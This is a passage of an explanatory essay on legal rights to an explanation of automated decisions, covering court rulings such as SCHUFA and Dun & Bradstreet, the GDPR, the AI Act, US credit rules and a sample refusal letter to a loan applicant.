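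The judgment also requires that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities may at first keep the criteria themselves secret. If a passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. This matters because the software was often wrong. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers cleared at least five out of six of the people the software had identified.

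This is unusually direct support for the derivation, from a court whose rulings bind 27 countries. However, the case challenged legislation, and the judges did not examine a working system or a complaint from a passenger who could not understand why she had been matched. Their ban on self-learning systems also depends on the word "pre-determined" in the directive, so it does not automatically apply to credit scores or medical advice. The point about opacity and remedies is easier to generalise.

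### Fair hearing and due process

Article 6 of the European Convention includes a right to a reasoned judgment and a right to adversarial proceedings, in which the parties can see and answer the material before the court. In *H. v. Belgium* (1987), a lawyer struck off the Antwerp bar could return only in "exceptional circumstances". Nothing in the rules or earlier decisions indicated what these might be, and the bar council rejected him without saying why his circumstances did not qualify. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. An applicant who faces an unexplained AI score is in a similar position, because she must argue her case without knowing what would count in her favour.

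In the United States, the corresponding guarantee is due process of law, which the Constitution protects. Two well-known cases on secret scores ended differently.

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether his sentence relied on accurate information.

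The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his COMPAS risk scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the scores. But the court held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that every sentencing report containing them must carry a warning. Among other things, the warning must say that the company behind COMPAS does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that some researchers have questioned whether the scores wrongly rate a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high-risk.

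The warning seems unlikely to help a defendant. Loomis was in the position Ana would be in if her bank showed her the income and missed payments it had on file but kept the formula secret. She could correct a wrong entry, but she could not argue that the bank gave missed payments too much weight or discover that it had applied the formula wrongly.

Teachers in Houston sued their school district over software that rated them by comparing their pupils' progress in tests with that of pupils elsewhere in Texas. The district used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers, but the vendor kept the method secret. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got limited access to the software under a confidentiality order and still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check them. Because each score depended on the others, correcting one teacher's score could have changed those of many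 colleagues, which gave the district a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He accepted that the vendor could keep its trade secrets, but he thought a court could then stop the district from using secret scores to dismiss teachers. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The parties settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. The case therefore ended without a final ruling that the scores were unconstitutional.

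The score mattered less in Loomis's case, where the judge could point to the rest of the file, than in Houston, where it could largely decide a teacher's future. Unlike most people who want an explanation, the teachers wanted the data and the code so that someone could recalculate the scores. A plain-English explanation of a teacher's low score would not have revealed an error in the calculation.

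### What a litigant needs when the judge uses AI

Courts now use AI. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, mention a Swedish program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts. They found no case law on what Article 6 requires of such systems. Because EU legislation already contains rights to an explanation but gives little detail about their content, they use theories of procedural justice to work out what an explanation should be like.

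These rights first call for an explanation specific to the litigant's case. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but offers only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives reasons for each classification. Those reasons are more useful to a litigant who wants to dispute the result than a general account of the system.

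Metikoš and van Domselaar also want the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. Otherwise a litigant may use her hearing to attack a factor that hardly counted. The main objection, from Zerilli and colleagues, is that this demand sets a double standard. On this view, the parties to a case already argue about a judge's stated reasons, whatever mood or upbringing lay behind them, so a plausible account of the AI's output should be enough too. Metikoš and van Domselaar accept that such an account lets people take part in a debate, but reply that it leaves the system's errors in place, and that one faulty system can affect far more cases than one faulty judge. They warn that friendly but unfaithful explanations could become "procedural sedatives", which make people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues.

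Finally, the people who come to court must be able to use the explanation, and many of them lack the money, time or training to examine software. A woman who asks how a system applied the benefit rules to her learns nothing from a description of neural networks. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that the justice system must also help litigants contest AI, since an explanation is only a first step.

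To meet these demands, courts might have to use simpler models, which are sometimes less accurate, and might have to give up language models altogether. Metikoš and van Domselaar think some loss of accuracy can be justified, and they suggest that litigants who understand a system will catch errors and so recover some of the lost accuracy. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements. If litigants rarely caught errors, the case for simpler models would have to rest on the value of taking part in one's own trial.

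### Private life

The right to private life limits what states may do with personal information. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in 1988 that people should be able to find out, in a form they can understand, what personal data automated files hold about them and why. A hidden risk score can defeat this right because the person does not know that anyone has combined her records or what they concluded.

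The Dutch government built a system of this kind, called SyRI, to detect benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to combine 17 categories of data held by public bodies, including work, debts, housing and benefits. A risk model then flagged people as worth investigating. The authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They had no duty to tell people they had been flagged, and the State kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it.

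Several civil society organisations, a trade union federation and two writers sued the State. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention. The judges accepted that the State may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The State maintained that SyRI was not a self-learning system, but the judges could not verify this because they had not seen the model. They also could not check whether it discriminated against people in the neighbourhoods where it was used. The State did not appeal.

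Transparency was central to the ruling, but giving each flagged person an explanation would not have been enough to uphold the law, because the judges also objected to the amount of data involved and to the lack of an independent check before each project. A resident who received a perfect explanation of her risk score could still have had good grounds to complain that the government should never have merged those files.

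### Non-discrimination

An unexplained recommendation can hide discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, in some cases over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It demanded that they repay entire years of benefits, and many families fell deep into debt. From 2013, a self-learning model helped the authority choose whom to check by giving each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications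 received no information about why the model had selected them. Parents who asked what they had done wrong could not get an answer either.

The clearest legal finding on the model came from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

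The lack of explanations prolonged the scandal but did not cause it. The nationality feature would have been just as discriminatory if every parent had known about it. The demands for full repayment came from a harsh interpretation of the benefits law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. An explanation could have exposed the problem earlier, because an official or parent who read "high risk, partly because the applicant is not Dutch" would have had reason to object.

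### Social media feeds and freedom of information

The right to freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information. Someone who does not know that a platform chose the posts she sees to keep her scrolling may take them for a fair sample of what people are saying. Freedom of thought is also relevant, because a feed can shape opinions without the reader noticing. That argument is harder to make in court, because newspapers and advertisers have always tried to influence people and it is unclear when influence becomes a violation.

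The EU's Digital Services Act gives Facebook's users rights directly against the platform. They cannot sue a private company under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states. Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what users see. Platforms must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several options for ordering content, users must be able to switch between them directly and easily from where the content appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system, such as a chronological feed.

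Article 27 requires transparency more than explanation, because every user gets the same text, which doesn't explain why a particular video appeared. The Act is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires each one to come with meaningful information about the main parameters used to decide who sees it.

In 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the apps had a chronological feed but did not display it prominently, and that they switched back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. On 2 October 2025, shortly before parliamentary elections, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the law. It found that moving to another part of an app is not a choice to return to profiling. It also held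 that making people repeat their choice wears them down and infringes their autonomy, which made the design a prohibited "dark pattern". The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and make the option easy to find, or pay 100,000 euros a day, up to 5 million.

Meta then argued both that the orders should lapse after the elections and that it would need six to twelve months to carry them out. Fabbri (2026) points out in *Ineffective by design* that if both arguments had succeeded, Meta would never have had to comply. Enforcement was on hold until the end of December, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, though not yet for about 4% of users. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. It described the freedom to gather information as a fundamental right that the Digital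 Services Act also protects. By then Meta had dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would pursue them in separate proceedings.

The appeal judges rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that Instagram users would not realise that a small downward arrow led to the other feed, because they thought the symbol was familiar enough. According to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders by August 2026, although it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders apply only in the Netherlands.

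Meta lost this case because the choice it offered users was hidden and kept resetting, and it could have lost even if it had explained its ranking perfectly. For feeds, control may therefore protect the right better than an explanation, provided that people use it. Fabbri notes that whether they will is still an open question, and the European Commission has invited outside researchers to study how often users use such settings.

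### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI treaty would put in writing some of the duties that otherwise have to be derived case by case. Article 8 obliges each state to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, adapted to the context and the risks.

Article 14 goes further by requiring states to ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. States must ensure that decision-makers document relevant information about any system that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people receive it where appropriate. The information must be sufficient for them to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. This would cover a refusal by a clerk who relied on a system's score as well as a fully automated refusal. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority.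 Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for anyone whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and says states should seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation", but Article 14 still sets a useful test. A list of factors would fail it if the list left Ana unable to contest her refusal. However, states owe these remedies only to the extent that their existing international obligations require them, so the treaty mostly spells out what a remedy involves rather than creating new grounds for one.

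The treaty lets signatories choose how to address private companies, and they have already made different choices. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

Nobody can rely on the treaty yet because it is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, the EU's. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are among those that have signed but not ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. It therefore still needed four ratifications, including at least three from member states because the EU is not one, and could not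 take effect before February 2027.

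## Finding out what the law requires an explanation to contain

Ana cannot rely on the Council of Europe's treaty yet. But if she lives in the European Union, she already has rights against her bank under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in this case is the bank.

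Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

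Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that makes such decisions to say so without being asked. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The idea comes from Recital 71, which says people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but create no duties of their own.

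In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. They pointed out that Article 13 requires controllers to give this information when they collect the data, before there is a decision to explain, and argued that Article 15 should mean the same thing because it uses the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, and that information is meaningful only if it helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

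National courts tended towards the narrower view. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighs across all cases. This can mislead the person who asks. In Górski's example, income makes up half of a model's weight overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. If Ana's bank told her that income usually matters most, she might look for a better-paid job when her missed payments were the bigger problem.

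### When a score counts as a decision

For years, loan applicants had nobody to ask about a credit score that their lender had bought from another company. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

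OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic under Article 15. The lender might have to explain it, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

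The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which closed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The judges split the article into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The CJEU read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
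2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate a person.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A bureau therefore makes an automated decision itself when the lender "draws strongly" on its score. It must give the person the information in Article 15, and it may produce the score only under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided such an exception, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

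The CJEU set no threshold for how much reliance on a score is too much, and it took the finding about near-automatic refusals from the German court. A bureau whose customers weigh its score against other evidence could therefore argue that they do not draw strongly on it. But the court's reasoning is not specific to credit. If employers in the EU rejected nearly everyone who scored "red" on a personality test, as Kyle Behm did in the United States, the company that ran the test would probably owe those applicants an explanation.

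Ana's bank computes its own score and refuses everyone who scores below 0, so Article 22 of the GDPR plainly applies. If a loan officer read each file and sometimes overruled the score, Article 22 might not apply, and Ana could lose her right under the GDPR to learn the logic behind the decision.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The SCHUFA ruling settled who owes the information but not what it must contain. The CJEU took up that question in a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy.

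The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. CK had won, but the agency provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again.

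The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. He listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court had reason to want a check because the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what the phone company had received.

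In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their right to contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly without first understanding the reasons. This argument resembles the derivation from human rights in the previous section, but it rests on a binding statute.

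The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her data were used in the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used them. The release is not binding, but this requirement fits the judgment, because a controller cannot explain the procedure without saying how it used the data.

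The CJEU held that sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Controllers also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The judges suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficiently transparent (a later section covers how to compute this). Ana might be told, "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the loan." That sentence alone would probably fall short of the test, because it does not tell her that the bank also used her income and address.

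The ruling suits a reader like Ana better than people who, like the Houston teachers, want to recalculate their scores. The CJEU did not forbid controllers from disclosing a formula alongside a plain account, but it did not adopt the Vienna expert's list. It also did not give CK a separate way to test whether the agency's account was true. She can check her own data for errors, and the agency must explain why the score it showed her differed from the one it sold. But if the agency described a procedure it had not used, she would probably need a regulator or a judge to find out.

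The judgment also barely addresses justification. Ana's bank could satisfy it by telling her that two years at her address added 0.2 points, without saying why the address should count. EU data protection authorities go further in their guidelines, which the CJEU cites on other points. According to Górski, they expect controllers to explain why they consider each category of data relevant. He argues that the right to explanation should always include a justification that sets out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them. He compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. A judge can't just write that the expert has decided the case. Górski's rule would be better for applicants, but it goes beyond what the CJEU has required so far.

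### Who rules on trade secrets

When asked for reasons, SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both claimed trade secrecy. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula may well qualify. The GDPR's recitals recognise the interest in protecting trade secrets, but under them this interest should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

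The CJEU decided that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person asking for the explanation may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a state cannot decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

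Eric Loomis would have been better off under this procedure, because someone other than the vendor would have had to examine the COMPAS method before he could be denied access to it. But the procedure still depends on regulators with the time and expertise to examine a model, and it can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. The case then went back to the Vienna court, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves national judges to decide the dispute.

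### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, people who apply for consumer credit in the EU have had a second, broader right under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. A directive requires member states to change their own laws, so Ana would rely on her country's version of the right.

The main difference is what triggers the right to an explanation. Under the GDPR, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, whereas the directive requires only that the assessment of Ana's creditworthiness involve automated processing of personal data. As Górski points out, this is a much lower threshold. Under the directive, Ana could ask for an explanation even if a loan officer had read her file, considered the score and made up his own mind.

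The lender must give Ana a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. It must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Ana can also express her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

"Logic" is no clearer here than in the GDPR. Górski lists possible meanings, from a bare statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. Because the wording is so similar, he expects courts to look to the GDPR for guidance. If they do, the test from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will apply to lenders who keep a human in the process. The requirement to explain risks is new. It can reasonably be read to mean that the bank must warn Ana that a score based on other people's records can be wrong about her.

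The directive does not cover every loan. Mortgages, for example, come under a separate directive, so a mortgage applicant may have neither of these rights if a human has properly considered their file.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the only article in these laws with "right to explanation" in its title. Article 86 applies when four things are true:

- A "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, takes a decision on the basis of the system's output.
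- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for hiring, education, public benefits and creditworthiness. Article 86 leaves out those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then require the deployer to explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. As under the Consumer Credit Directive, the duty can apply even when a human took the decision. It also covers the whole decision, not just the score. If a recruiter rejected someone partly because of an AI ranking and partly because of an interview, the employer would have to explain both.

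The right has two exceptions. EU law, or national law that complies with it, may restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes from the second exception that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. That seems right for an ordinary consumer loan. But "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 still applies wherever other EU law does not provide the right, which might include mortgage applications.

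Ana might face another obstacle, because the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. If the bank's staff had written her formula by hand instead of deriving it from past loans, it might not count as AI under the Act. The GDPR and the directive have no such requirement.

#### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Article 86, which sets out the right to explanation, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The postponement covers the systems in Annex III, including those for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It is unclear whether the right to explanation was also postponed.

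The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not on its face delay Article 86. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus does not mention or amend it. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting point. The stated reasons for the delay also don't concern Article 86. They were missing technical standards and national authorities that states had been slow to set up, and a bank does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her.

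The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply yet. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 covers no systems until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read.

The second argument, from Article 111(2), is harder to answer. Under the amended article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Deployers are operators. Read literally, this would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it kept using an old model unchanged, even after 2027. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line. The European Union's explanation of the change is mainly about giving providers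 time, which suggests that the legislators were not thinking of people who ask for reasons, but the text is broader than that purpose.

A careful deployer would answer requests under Article 86 now, because it would need the same records to answer a GDPR request. A person who has been refused would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the changes to the AI Act. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

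### Refusals of credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. If it used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to see that score and the main factors that lowered it.

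The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against them. So Ana's notice could list "length of residence" without telling her whether two years was too short or too long.

The lender has some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The commentary accepts two methods, and they can produce different notices. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn 28,000 euros on average, with one missed payment and three years at their address:

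| | Ana's points | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Missed payments | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Time at address | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ana falls short by 0.6 on missed payments and by 0.1 on length of residence, and her income is slightly higher than theirs. The notice would list missed payments first and length of residence second. The other method compares her with all applicants, who earn 40,000 euros on average in this example. By that comparison she falls short by 0.9 on missed payments, 0.5 on income and 0.2 on length of residence, so income becomes the second reason. Both notices would be lawful, but she would not learn from either that one fewer missed payment would have been enough.

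In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes these rules, took the position that lenders cannot excuse a vague notice on the grounds that their algorithm is too complicated to understand. The CJEU reached the same view on complexity in 2025. The American duty requires a less thorough explanation than the European one, but it applies to every refusal, so applicants need not prove that a machine made the decision.

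State laws are beginning to extend the duty beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers of high-risk systems to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Deployers also had to say how far the system contributed to the decision, what kinds of data it used and where the data came from. This is more demanding than Regulation B. But in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further changes, so the 2024 wording shows what legislators wanted more reliably than it shows companies' current obligations.

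California adopted privacy rules that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on that technology by 1 January 2027. On request, they must tell a consumer why they used the technology, how its logic worked and what the outcome was for her. These requirements cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses may withhold trade secrets. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law, so an applicant in Ana's position would depend mostly on the federal notice.

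### South Korea, Canada and India

South Korea, like the EU, combines data protection law with a general AI law. Since March 2024, its Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" systems, including those that screen loan applications. Their operators must plan how to explain the result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the system, but only as far as this is technically feasible. This limit lets complexity excuse an incomplete explanation, which the EU court refused to allow. A Korean lender with a very opaque model may therefore have to explain less under the AI Basic Act than one with a simple model, which gives lenders a reason to prefer opaque models.

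In Canada, the duty to explain a decision depends on who makes it and where. *SCITUS*, a Canadian vendor's compliance guide (Etemad, 2026), describes a mix of federal and provincial rules. A federal AI bill died in January 2025. In June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not introduce a successor, and it tabled a privacy bill, C-36. Federal institutions must follow a directive on automated decision-making, which requires an impact assessment and a meaningful explanation for the people affected. Since June 2026 the directive has also covered their older systems.

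Quebec imposes the clearest duty on companies. Under its Law 25, a company that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated means must tell her so by the time it informs her of the decision. If she asks, the company must also tell her what personal information it used, along with the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. This duty is easier to apply than one to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", because it specifies what the company must list.

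India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision about someone to ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent, but it gives people no right to have an automated decision explained. The rules issued in November 2025 gave organisations 18 months before this duty applied. The duty would protect Ana from a payment wrongly recorded as missed if the bank complied, but without an explanation she would be less able to notice if it had not. However, the Reserve Bank of India has long told banks to give loan applicants the main reasons for a rejection in writing.

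### The duties side by side

| Duty | When it applies | What the person can learn | Main limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which data | A regulator or court may limit disclosure to protect trade secrets or other people's data | In force |
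| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Consumer credit only, without mortgages | Applies through national laws since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives way to other EU rights to explanation | Start date open to dispute |
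| US Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | Need not say how a factor counted | In force |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Purpose, logic and outcome | Trade secrets, much banking data | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Quebec's Law 25 | Exclusively automated decision | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Does not cover decisions in which a human takes part | In force |
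| South Korea's data protection law | Fully automated decision with significant effects | An explanation of the decision | Does not cover decisions in which a human takes part | In force |

### A notice to Ana

A bank in the EU could meet the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive with a single letter. The letter below lists every item of data and where it came from, so that Ana can spot mistakes. It describes the procedure the bank actually used, in words and simple arithmetic, and shows which changes would have led to a different result. It also warns that the score may be wrong, because the directive requires an explanation of the risks.

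The sentence about why the bank uses these three facts is a justification, which the CJEU has not clearly required. It is still worth including, because the bank will find it hard to write truthfully if it has never checked whether time at an address helps to predict repayment.

> Dear Ana,
>
> We have refused your loan application of 1 December 2026. A computer program made this decision using a score. No member of staff was involved.
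>
> The program used only three facts about you:
>
> - your income of 30,000 euros a year, which you gave in your application
> - two missed payments in our records, on your credit card on 14 March 2025 and on your overdraft on 2 June 2025
> - your two years at your current address, which you gave in your application
>
> Every application starts at −1 point. Your income added 1.5 points, your missed payments took away 1.2, and your time at your address added 0.2. This gave you a score of −0.5. We lend to people who score 0 or more.
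>
> You would have got the loan if any one of these had been true and the other facts had stayed the same:
>
> - you had missed one payment instead of two
> - your income had been 40,000 euros
> - you had lived at your address for seven years
>
> We use these three facts because they helped to predict which of our past customers repaid their loans. The score is only an estimate based on other people's records, so it can be wrong about you. It will also be wrong if any of the facts above are wrong.
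>
> If you think we have made a mistake, or there is something we should know, you can call us on the number at the top of this letter. A member of staff will explain the decision, listen to you and review it if you ask. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

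## Choosing between a simple system and a complex one

Ana's bank can write her such a letter because its formula has only three features. Suppose the bank could buy a model that combines hundreds of features and predicts repayment better, but that nobody can interpret. To give Ana an explanation she can follow, the bank could either keep a simple model, which may predict less well, or use the new model and explain it with a simpler one, which may not match what the new model does. People often call both options "the trade-off between accuracy and explainability", but the second puts at risk the faithfulness of the explanation, not the accuracy of the predictions.

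### Accuracy and faithfulness

To state the first trade-off exactly, let size(f) measure the complexity of a model f, for example by its number of rules, and let error(f) be the share of people for whom it gives the wrong result. The best a bank can do with models up to size k is

E(k) = the lowest error(f) among all models f with size(f) ≤ k

Raising the size limit k adds models to choose from and removes none, so E(k) can only fall or stay the same. The error added by limiting size is the difference between E(k) and the lowest error at any size, and it can be zero. In practice, a small model can even seem more accurate than a large one, because the large one may fit chance patterns in the bank's past records and then do worse on new applicants.

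*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) expresses the same choice as finding the model f that minimises a single sum, error(f) + λ × size(f), where λ is the extra error one would accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

In the second trade-off, the bank keeps its complex model f and looks for a simple stand-in g:

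F(k) = the highest share of cases in which g and f give the same output, among all g with size(g) ≤ k

The truth does not appear in this formula. A perfect stand-in would repeat all of f's mistakes.

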